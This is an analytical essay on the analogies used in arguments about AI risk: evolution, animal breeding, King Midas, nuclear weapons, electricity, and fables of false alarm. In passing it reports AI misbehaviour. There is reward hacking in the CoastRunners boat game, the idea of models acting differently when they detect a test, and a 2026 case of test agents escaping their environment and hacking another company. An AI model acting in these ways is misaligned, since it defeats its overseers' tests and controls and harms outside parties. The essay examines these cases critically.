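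Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, which is 2. Given the input 3, it predicts 6, but the right answer is 9, so the squared error is 9. The slope of the error is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, which is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the error. If the program raises the weight by 0.18, a hundredth of the slope's size, the prediction rises to 6.54 and the squared error falls to about 6.05. Large language models have billions of weights, and the program adjusts them all at once. Later in training, people or other programs score the model's answers, and a similar procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

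The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thinks this difference ruins the comparison. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he compares the genome to the code that sets up an AI's training, and the connections in a person's brain to the AI's weights. Natural selection adjusts the genome, and each new brain then learns from scratch. A modern person's brain learns from the start in a world with ice cream, rather than learning in the ancient world and encountering ice cream later. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two AI systems trained on different data, whereas people worry that a single system will behave well in training and badly afterwards. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more than one system does in two settings, so Pope thinks the comparison makes AI look less predictable than it is.

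He also explains why people want ice cream. When someone eats it, the brain's inherited circuits register a reward, and the person wants more. He concludes that AI companies should avoid rewarding systems for doing bad things. He admits this is hard, because companies often use another trained network to give the rewards and don't know exactly what that network rewards.

Pope also argues that natural selection could not have made ancient humans want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, learns a great deal about human values from text before anyone trains it to act on them. This is an advantage but not a guarantee, since a system can learn what people want without adopting it as a goal.

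The strength of Pope's objection depends partly on how much of what people want is learned during their lives. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, answering a question in CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), agrees that evolution mostly designed a way of learning. He says a rival school, which includes Pinker, gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and that Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school. If the rival school is right, natural selection shaped human wants more directly, and the comparison with training is better than Pope allows.

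### A closer match in human learning?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also think gradient descent is more like a person's learning than like evolution, since gradient descent and learning both change the network that produces the behaviour. (The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and Barnett is the same writer who objected to most AI analogies.) They say a child raised in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely grow up to think so too, so in that case you do get what you train for.

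The historical record supports the example less well. Medieval Christians did learn that lending at interest was a sin, but Italian bankers, who had learned it too, still earned interest by hiding it in the exchange rates of bills payable in other cities. Their upbringing predicted what they professed better than it predicted what they did when they could make money.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but think the difference makes matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the online supplement to their book, points out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that made people actually friendly were a simple way to make them look friendly, which helped them survive. At two bytes a weight, Meta's language model Llama 3.1, with 405 billion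 weights, takes up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. Such a model can store a huge number of patterns for sounding friendly without being friendly, just as you can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

Pope had already disputed part of this, pointing out that gradient descent also has a strong bias towards simple solutions. It isn't obvious that real friendliness is the more complicated solution for a network that has learned from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply also weakens their own analogy with evolution. The more training differs from natural selection, the less anyone can infer about it from the ice cream example, and the more they need evidence from AI systems themselves.

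The comparison with evolution still shows that selection for one result can produce a mind that wants something else, so it is wrong to assume that a system trained to be helpful must want to help. It can't show how often gradient descent would produce this mismatch, or how large the mismatch would be.

### Whether abilities would suddenly leap ahead

Some researchers also use evolution to argue that AI will suddenly become far more capable, and that the methods that had kept it safe will then stop working. They call this a sharp left turn. Human brains changed little while people went from stone tools to spacecraft, so a trained AI might likewise gain abilities much faster than its training process had been adding them.

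Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human leap in capabilities to culture. He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the genome once. For most animals, all that learning is lost at death. Once people could pass on even a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge could build up around 100,000 times faster than genes could change. AI companies have no comparable wasted learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. Pope thinks AI could still improve very quickly by doing AI research, but by a different mechanism, which he expects to leave more room for experiments.

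Quintin Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting the speed of AI progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison. That objection seems hasty, because Pope's standard excludes a comparison only if we understand the mechanism in the old case and know the new case lacks it, which is a good reason to drop any analogy. A better objection is that we may not understand the leap in human abilities as well as he thinks.

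### How strange human wants are

Another objection to the evolution analogy is that people turned out fairly normal. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* observes that humans have no boundless desire for sucralose, the calorie-free sweetener that is another of the book's examples. Nobody starves from eating it in place of food, and by helping people avoid obesity it may even bring them closer to what natural selection favours. The alien's guess that humans would like bear fat with honey and salt was not so bad either. Someone tried it and described it as surprisingly good in the title of their account.

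But "normal" here means normal to humans, who are not neutral judges. Contraception is a drastic departure if the standard is genetic fitness. At 2023 birth rates, South Korean women would have an average of 0.72 children each, well below the 2.1 or so needed to keep the population steady. Still, there are more than eight billion people, so human genes have done extremely well so far. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the departure has only begun, because people have had reliable contraception for only a few generations and may later have much more powerful technology.

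### Dogs, foxes and tigers

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano suggests that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond that range.

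Dogs are the obvious example. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* notes that dogs release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces, and that they have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Most modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that AI developers have better tools than dog breeders, who must wait for a useful mutation and can't give a dog the concept of human welfare.

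A Soviet experiment shows how fast this can work. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing only those that tolerated people best. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were in the tamest class, eager for human contact and whimpering for attention, and by the twentieth it was 35%. Some of the foxes also had floppy ears and patchy coats, which nobody had selected for, though later researchers pointed out that some of these traits were already present in farmed foxes.

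Defenders of the evolution comparison can cite such side effects. Breeders wanted pugs with flat faces and also got pugs that struggle to breathe. Tigers are a clearer example. Their bright orange coats stand out to humans, but deer can't tell orange from green, so natural selection never worked against the colour. Like the deer, AI developers may miss some faults, and those faults would remain after developers had selected against the ones they saw in testing.

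Breeding therefore gives more hope than natural selection does, but only for behaviour that someone can observe. The essay itself includes a scenario in which dogs bred to superintelligence replace humans with better owners who throw the ball all day. It also claims that developers have "complete control" over what they reward, but Pope, who is on the same side, doesn't believe this. Dogs kill a few dozen people a year in the United States, which is a very good record for tens of millions of animals, but a single failure by a superintelligence might be enough to destroy humanity.

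### King Midas

In Ovid's version of the story, the god Bacchus lets King Midas choose a gift. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his bread and wine do too. Russell uses the story to warn against giving a machine an objective that leaves out something people care about.

The story fits an older picture of AI, in which a person writes down a goal and the machine pursues exactly that. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score would go with winning. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. In *More Was Possible*, Collier points out that Yudkowsky's early warnings were also about hand-written AI, and that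 his conclusions stayed the same when the technology changed.

Language models mostly don't take instructions as literally as Bacchus took Midas's wish. If you ask one for the fastest way to the airport, it won't suggest driving on the pavement, even though you never ruled that out, because it has learned from text in which people constantly leave things unsaid.

A company can still make Midas's mistake earlier, when it decides what to reward. If users give high ratings to flattery, a company that trains on ratings will get a model that flatters, even though the model has learned that people say they want honesty. Christiano doubts that anyone could build a reward that an arbitrarily intelligent system could safely pursue as hard as possible. He has more hope for rewards that become more sophisticated along with the system.

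People often tell the Midas story and the ice cream story together, but they describe opposite failures. Midas got exactly what he asked for, while natural selection produced creatures that wanted something other than what it selected for. A perfectly worded objective would have saved Midas, but it doesn't help if training fails to instil it. Midas could also undo his wish, which Russell's warning leaves out. When he begged for help, Bacchus told him to wash in a river, and this removed the gift.

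### Nuclear weapons

People compare AI with nuclear weapons to argue that a technology can threaten everyone, and that governments can control such a technology by treaty. A reader can accept either argument without the other.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement compared the threat from AI to those from pandemics and nuclear war. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to this ranking, arguing that Russian aggression in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent danger, while most of the signatories seemed to think runaway AI still needed a major scientific advance. They added that the company heads who signed should have shut down their data centres if they thought their present systems or the next ones might kill everyone. This is a fair challenge to the signatories' consistency, but competition could also explain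 why someone would keep building something they feared. The bomb proves that people can build something that endangers civilisation, but it doesn't help to show that AI is another such thing, because physicists knew how a bomb would destroy a city before anyone dropped one.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to the case for an AI treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. Yudkowsky and Soares want similar controls on AI. According to Collier, they propose that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

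An AI programme would be harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme. Making a bomb takes uranium or plutonium and large plants to produce the material, and instruments around the world pick up the shock of a test. Even so, Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public only in 2002. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could probably find the building, but they would struggle to tell what the chips were computing. The finished model is also a file that a thief could copy, unlike a warhead.

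AI's civilian benefits are also much harder to separate from its dangers than those of nuclear technology. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons need about 90%, so a country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power. The separation isn't perfect, since India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI has no equivalent of an enrichment level, and the same general system might design medicines or weapons. According to Collier, more mainstream AI safety groups think controls as strict as those in the book would wreck the world economy.

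Autonomy matters most for what a treaty could achieve. People decide whether to launch a nuclear warhead, and deterrence works by influencing them. No treaty would bind a superintelligence that had escaped its makers, so an agreement would have to work before anyone built one. But autonomy also gives governments a reason for restraint that they never had with the bomb, because a misaligned superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as well as that country's enemies. That reason will persuade only leaders who expect to lose control, since those who trust their engineers to keep control will see a superintelligence as a weapon that wins every war.

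### Electricity and "normal technology"

The most developed reassuring comparison is with electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They contrast their view of AI as a normal technology with the habit of treating it as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they clarify that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

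Their argument is about the time between an invention and its effects. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, and didn't reach half until around 1920. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), an interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan says AI faces so many bottlenecks of this kind that its effects will take decades, not months or years. People would then have time to notice and fix problems, as Barnett and colleagues say people did with cars, planes and electricity.

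However, unlike electricity, which does nothing until someone connects it, an AI agent can act where nobody has invited it. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, another company. Hugging Face had not adopted those agents, so slow adoption did not protect it. Although the internet took decades to spread, an agent that gets onto it can use all of it at once.

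This seriously weakens the comparison but doesn't invalidate it. Slow adoption still limits what AI systems could seize, because people run the mines, factories and power stations and will hand them over gradually, if at all. It protects much better against a takeover of the economy than against an attack through a computer network.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk he gave shortly before the attack became public, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously, but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. After the attack, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote more than 13,000 words on it and similar cases in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They say much of the AI safety community sees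 a crisis for alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. They present their own view, which they still call "normal technology", as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

### The answer inside each comparison

Each of these comparisons assumes an answer to a disputed question. Readers who find one convincing can check whether they had already accepted the answer in the third column.

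| Comparison | Disputed question | Answer it assumes | More direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Where do an AI's goals come from? | Side effects of training | Training systems towards a known goal and looking for others |
| King Midas | How does AI read instructions? | To the letter | Tests in which the literal reading scores better than the intended one |
| Nuclear weapons | Can states control the technology? | Yes, with inspections | Trials of ways to verify what a data centre is computing |
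| Electricity | How fast does it spread? | Over decades | Records of adoption, and of agents acting where nobody adopted them |

The four questions are separate, so someone could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that training produces strange goals, and with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI spreads slowly. She would expect misaligned systems, but also years to catch them while people still ran most of the economy. If she changed her mind only about the speed, she would expect the same systems but far less time to catch them.

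## The falling sky: false alarms, panic and who gains from it

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity to make a point about the technology. Other sceptics prefer comparisons about the people who fear AI. The best known are fables in which animals flee from an imaginary disaster.

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire et al., 2024), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, begins with a fable from the Jātaka, a collection of stories about the Buddha's earlier lives. A ripe fruit falls on a hare's head, and the hare thinks the Earth is ending. It runs, other hares follow, and soon deer, buffalo, tigers and elephants join the stampede. A lion stops them before they run into the sea. In the American version, the frightened animal is Chicken Little, who is hit on the head by an acorn and thinks the sky is falling. The philosopher Don Howard tells the end of that story in a blog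 post criticising Elon Musk, who had called AI an existential risk in 2017. Chicken Little persuades Henny Penny and Ducky Lucky that the end is near, and a fox offers them shelter in his lair and eats them.

People use these stories to argue that warnings of extinction rest on trivial evidence, that the panic does harm of its own, and that somebody profits from it. Any of these charges can be true without the others. A false alarm might harm nobody, a true one might cause a deadly crush at the exits, and people can exploit fear of a real danger as easily as fear of an imaginary one.

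### What the lion did

The Jātaka story is less dismissive of alarms than the short version suggests. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' translation, *The Birth Story about the Pounding Sound*, the fruit lands on a palm leaf and the hare only hears the thud. The hare had just been wondering what would happen to it if the Earth were destroyed, and it runs without looking back.

The lion roars three times to halt the stampede and asks who saw the Earth collapsing. The elephants say the lions know, the lions say the tigers know, and so on through ten kinds of animal until the hares point to one hare. The lion guesses that a fruit must have fallen, but he asks the herd to wait while he carries the hare back to the grove to check. He finds the fruit and sees that the ground is whole, then returns and tells the animals not to be afraid.

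Jecker and colleagues quote the reassurance but leave out the inspection, which matters for the moral. The closing verses blame the animals because they "hastened not to view the scene" and listened to gossip instead. A lion who dismissed the hare's report without looking would have made the same mistake as the herd, even though he happened to be right. But the lion in the story did stop the stampede before he investigated, so a sceptic can fairly cite him in favour of staying calm while somebody checks.

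The questioning of the animals gives sceptics a better argument than the fruit does. A hundred thousand hares ran, but they added nothing to the first hare's evidence, because each had relied on another. Long lists of people who warn about AI can mislead in the same way, since those people may also have relied on one another. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces two of the most discussed warnings of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the scenario "AI 2027", to one chain of reasoning that goes back to Good and Bostrom, so the two warnings are not independent.

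However, AI researchers mostly pass on an argument, which each of them can check for mistakes, whereas the hares passed on a report of something only one of them claimed to have witnessed. An expert who checks an argument and finds no mistakes provides some evidence that it is sound, though less than if she had reached the conclusion on her own.

### Earlier predictions of doom

Sceptics often list earlier alarms to support the charge that the evidence for AI risk is trivial. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end on 22 October 1844. In 1910 some people bought pills to protect themselves from poisonous gas in the tail of Halley's comet. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer. The sceptics conclude that the alarm about AI will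 also prove false.

In "Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument" (2024), Scott Alexander responds to someone who compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. He argues that people have also worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, so anyone making the comparison has to explain why AI is more like coffee than tobacco. He looks for a charitable reading of the argument and finds no good one. If the coffee story is an example to show that alarms can be false, it refutes only people who think they never are. If it is a reminder of many similar cases, someone would have to show that needless panics outnumber neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. If it is a single piece of evidence, it is very weak evidence once you know that the speaker went looking for false alarms.

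Alexander admits that his own side argues the same way. Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is no more evidence about superintelligence than the coffee story is. Coffee was also a poor example, because rulers feared that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and people did. In July 1789, Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café two days before the storming of the Bastille.

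A sceptic can do better by counting alarms instead of picking one. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time from how often it has happened so far. If *s* of the last *n* alarms were true, the chance that the next is true is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After 20 false alarms, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/22 chance, or about 4.5%, that the next alarm is true. That is low, but far too high to ignore if the alarm is that everyone could die.

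However, the rule starts from the generous assumption that every possible rate of true alarms is equally likely, which gives the first alarm a 50% chance of being true. Suppose someone instead expected one alarm in 100 to be true, as confidently as if she had already seen 100 cases. After 20 false alarms, her estimate would be 1/120, or about 0.8%. Twenty false alarms are a good reason to lower an estimate, but they can't bring it close to zero on their own. In Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf does come after the villagers have stopped responding to false alarms.

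Anyone counting false alarms also has to decide which alarms were false. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the layer is slowly recovering. A list of disasters that never happened might include this one, even though the warning prevented the worst of it. The alarms must also be similar enough to count together. Miller worked out his date from the Bible and Ehrlich extrapolated from population growth, and neither method has much to do with how companies train AI systems.

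Howard also cites the poor record of technology forecasting. A 1937 report to President Roosevelt failed to anticipate nuclear energy, radar and antibiotics, among much else. But those were failures to foresee technologies, so they give no reason to think that unforeseen technology will be safe. Howard made the same kind of mistake in his own post when he wrote that nobody was trying to build a general AI, because the market wanted specialised systems. DeepMind had been trying since 2010, and general-purpose models are now the industry's main product.

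### Why the record contains no true alarms

Any list of past alarms about human extinction will contain only false ones, however dangerous the past was, because nobody would have survived a true one to record it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate the kinds of catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing.

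Philosophers disagree about whether the anthropic shadow is a real bias. Suppose that either none of 20 past alarms could have come true, or each had a 50% chance of doing so. In the second case, humanity's chance of surviving all 20 was about one in a million. By ordinary reasoning, our survival is therefore overwhelming evidence for the first possibility. Believers in the anthropic shadow reply that anyone considering the question must have survived, so we were certain to observe survival under either possibility and it cannot favour one over the other.

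The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him. Teruji Thomas argues in "Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow" that our survival is likewise evidence about the risks we have faced. This seems right, but it doesn't help the sceptic of AI risk much. Having survived comets and prophecies is good evidence that they are not very deadly, but weak evidence about a technology nobody has built yet.

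The shadow also applies only to alarms about extinction. Many warnings are about disasters that would leave survivors, and some of those have come true. Engineers warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* before it broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

### How small a chance deserves attention

The philosopher Huw Price uses that accident to explain what is wrong with dismissing unlikely dangers. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) states that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. When they asked to delay the launch, NASA officials said the request appalled them, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

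NASA's managers said the target for catastrophic failure was one launch in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that the engineers he asked put the real risk at about one in 100. Price thinks a danger to the whole species calls for a much stricter standard than either. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk we might accept from AI. By Laplace's rule, it would take almost ten million false alarms in a row to bring the estimated risk down that far.

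Price acknowledges that *Challenger* differs from AI. The engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and the launch was the next day. An institution was also responsible for weighing their advice, though it did so badly, and he says nothing comparable exists yet for AI. He therefore thinks the responsibility falls on influential bodies such as the journal *Nature*. In 2023 its editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price calls their dismissal little short of reckless, because they had nothing like the expertise needed to show that the risk was small enough to ignore.

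Like Gowers's calculation, the principle is a better reason to investigate a danger than to act on it, because halting AI would mean giving up far more than funding research would. Jecker and colleagues point out that AI has helped researchers find two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, and that slowing it down could deprive people of such benefits. A false alarm could therefore do harm too, if patients died waiting for a drug. Price is right that extinction is worse than delay, but we would still have to calculate how much delay a given probability of extinction would justify.

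Howard objects that if extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every possible benefit, and no innovation could go ahead. Price calls this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens an absurdly large harm if you refuse. He answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer only if expert estimates of those probabilities are reliable. A simpler reply is that nobody has to treat extinction as infinitely bad. Eight billion deaths is a finite number, so if the probability is small enough, it is reasonable to give other concerns priority.

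### The asteroid that missed

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. It was roughly 60 metres across, big enough to devastate a city, and there was a chance it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's estimate of that chance passed 1% in late January 2025. It reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever given for an object that size or larger, but six days later it had fallen to 0.004%.

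An observer who knew only these numbers might think that the astronomers had panicked and then changed their minds. In fact the probability usually rises before it falls, even when an asteroid is going to miss. Imagine the places where the asteroid might be on that day as points along a line a million kilometres long, all equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. More observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%. Then another night's observations shorten the line again, the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing. (The real calculation is more complicated, but it behaves in this way.)

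The miss did not prove that the 3.1% estimate was wrong, since about 31 in 32 asteroids with that probability of hitting should miss. Like the lion, the astronomers took a small chance seriously. They published the number without telling anyone to run, and kept observing until they had an answer.

AI researchers have no equivalent of that line. The astronomers, like Bethe and his colleagues in 1942, had a theory to calculate with, and they could also measure the asteroid's position more precisely each week. A capable AI system might behave differently when it detects a test, whereas observing an asteroid doesn't change its course. So the asteroid is a good model of how to respond to an alarm, but nobody can yet settle in the same way whether the alarm about AI is justified.

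### Whether talk of extinction hides other harms

Jecker and colleagues object to the stampede because it draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. They mention a study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender, and a lawyer whom a US court fined $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They say that most discussions of AI also leave out existential risks from other sources, such as nuclear weapons and climate change. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which they quote, is an exception. Their conclusion is milder than the fable, since they want people to take existential risk seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns".

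Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in steps:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
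3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They doubt most of the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives had plenty of influence on policy before anyone mentioned extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. As for the second premise, attention to one danger need not take attention away from another, because the same oversight of AI companies might reduce both dangers.

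These are examples, not measurements, and choosing different politicians might give a different result. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. The paper concedes that there may be trade-offs. For instance, a company worried about bias might focus on cleaning its training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

A related argument is that people need not study takeover scenarios, because AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as greed and carelessness, which people already have good reasons to guard against. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every bad decision counts as a human failing, the same claim is true of any technology and gives no guidance. To know which failings matter most, people would have to study how a catastrophe might happen.

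### Testing the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

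Participants read five news headlines with opening paragraphs, all about AI's catastrophic risks, all about its present harms or all about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened. The table gives the average difference between people who read the catastrophic-risk headlines and people who read nothing.

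| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| How much present harms would matter | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |
| How likely present harms are | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |

Extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument. Testing many hypotheses produces some effects by chance, and after a correction for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also did not reappear in the larger Study 3. The published figures imply that Study 3 had a margin of error of about 0.3 on that question, so its result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. People in every group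 thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a frightened reader forgets about bias and job losses. But the experiments measured opinions right after one short reading, not the effect of years of headlines. The result also leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose which risks to discuss, even if its members are worried about more than one.

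The replies in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* were mostly about how to weigh present people against future ones. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, agrees with Jecker and colleagues. She objects to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because it lets uncertain benefits to a limitless number of future people outweigh definite harms to people now. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, call for a bioethics that covers several generations. Jecker and colleagues answered their commentators in *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), a title that suggests they had not changed their minds.

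But someone can worry about extinction from AI without accepting longtermism. A person who cares only about people alive today still has a reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone. The risk therefore deserves some weight either way, and the dispute over future generations affects only how much.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a different complaint, about whose lives the fear concerns. It describes misinformation campaigns that damaged politics in Kenya before large language models existed, and argues that people in poorer countries have more to lose from harms of this kind. It also mentions a warning from Britain's House of Lords that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although the Lords would not rule out catastrophe. These are reasonable points about priorities, but they don't show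 that attention to extinction keeps governments from dealing with misinformation, which many governments neglected long before they had heard of superintelligence.

### Whether there has been a stampede

The animals in the Jātaka nearly died because they all ran, but people have mostly not panicked about AI. In a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries, cited by Jecker and colleagues, 54% of people said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said that the products made them nervous. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to be more involved in governing AI, found that campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. They put this down partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth. Warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health moved people more.

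Fear could still do harm on a smaller scale. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera, has said that talk of extinction puts students off working in AI because they don't want to help kill everyone. Some students probably do feel this way, but Ng's evidence was anecdotal. It would take a survey of students' choices to find out how many are put off and whether others enter the field because the danger interests them.

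There is some evidence that fear of AI has drawn people into the field. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind get funding when few others took AGI seriously. If Altman is right, the man best known for warning against superintelligence helped speed up its development. That is a more serious harm than putting off a few students, and the warnings could have caused it only if they were at least partly right about what AI could become.

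### The fox

Critics most often accuse AI companies of profiting from the fear. A company that calls its product powerful enough to end humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful. It may hope that politicians will turn to it for advice, or pass rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Ng claimed in 2023 that some large companies were promoting fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. Tumilty says the talk also lets technology leaders "hype up their work well beyond its current capacity" while avoiding concrete risks that would be inconvenient to fix. The University of Washington press release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* refers to "spotlight-seeking luminaries".

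Jecker and colleagues make the more careful charge that AI companies have a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to bias a person's judgement. They rightly say that this makes the companies a poor source of ethical guidance. Their evidence of the industry's influence is weaker. They write that most of the 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in a 2019 review came from the technology industry, but the review counted 19 from private companies. Those guidelines were also about AI ethics in general, so they aren't evidence of where the fear of extinction came from. Good and Bostrom both wrote about that danger before any of today's leading AI companies were selling chatbots.

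Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries normally play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI system that frightens its makers might well impress customers, whereas learning that cigarettes cause cancer doesn't make people buy more of them. Even so, advertising this way is risky, because a company that persuades a government that its product could kill everyone gives the government a strong reason to block its sale.

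Many of the people giving the warning don't have the same interests as the executives. Hinton left Google in 2023 to criticise the industry freely, and Bengio and Russell are university professors. Several employees, including Coxon, have also given warnings when they left AI companies. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, but his willingness to lose that much money suggests that his warnings weren't marketing.

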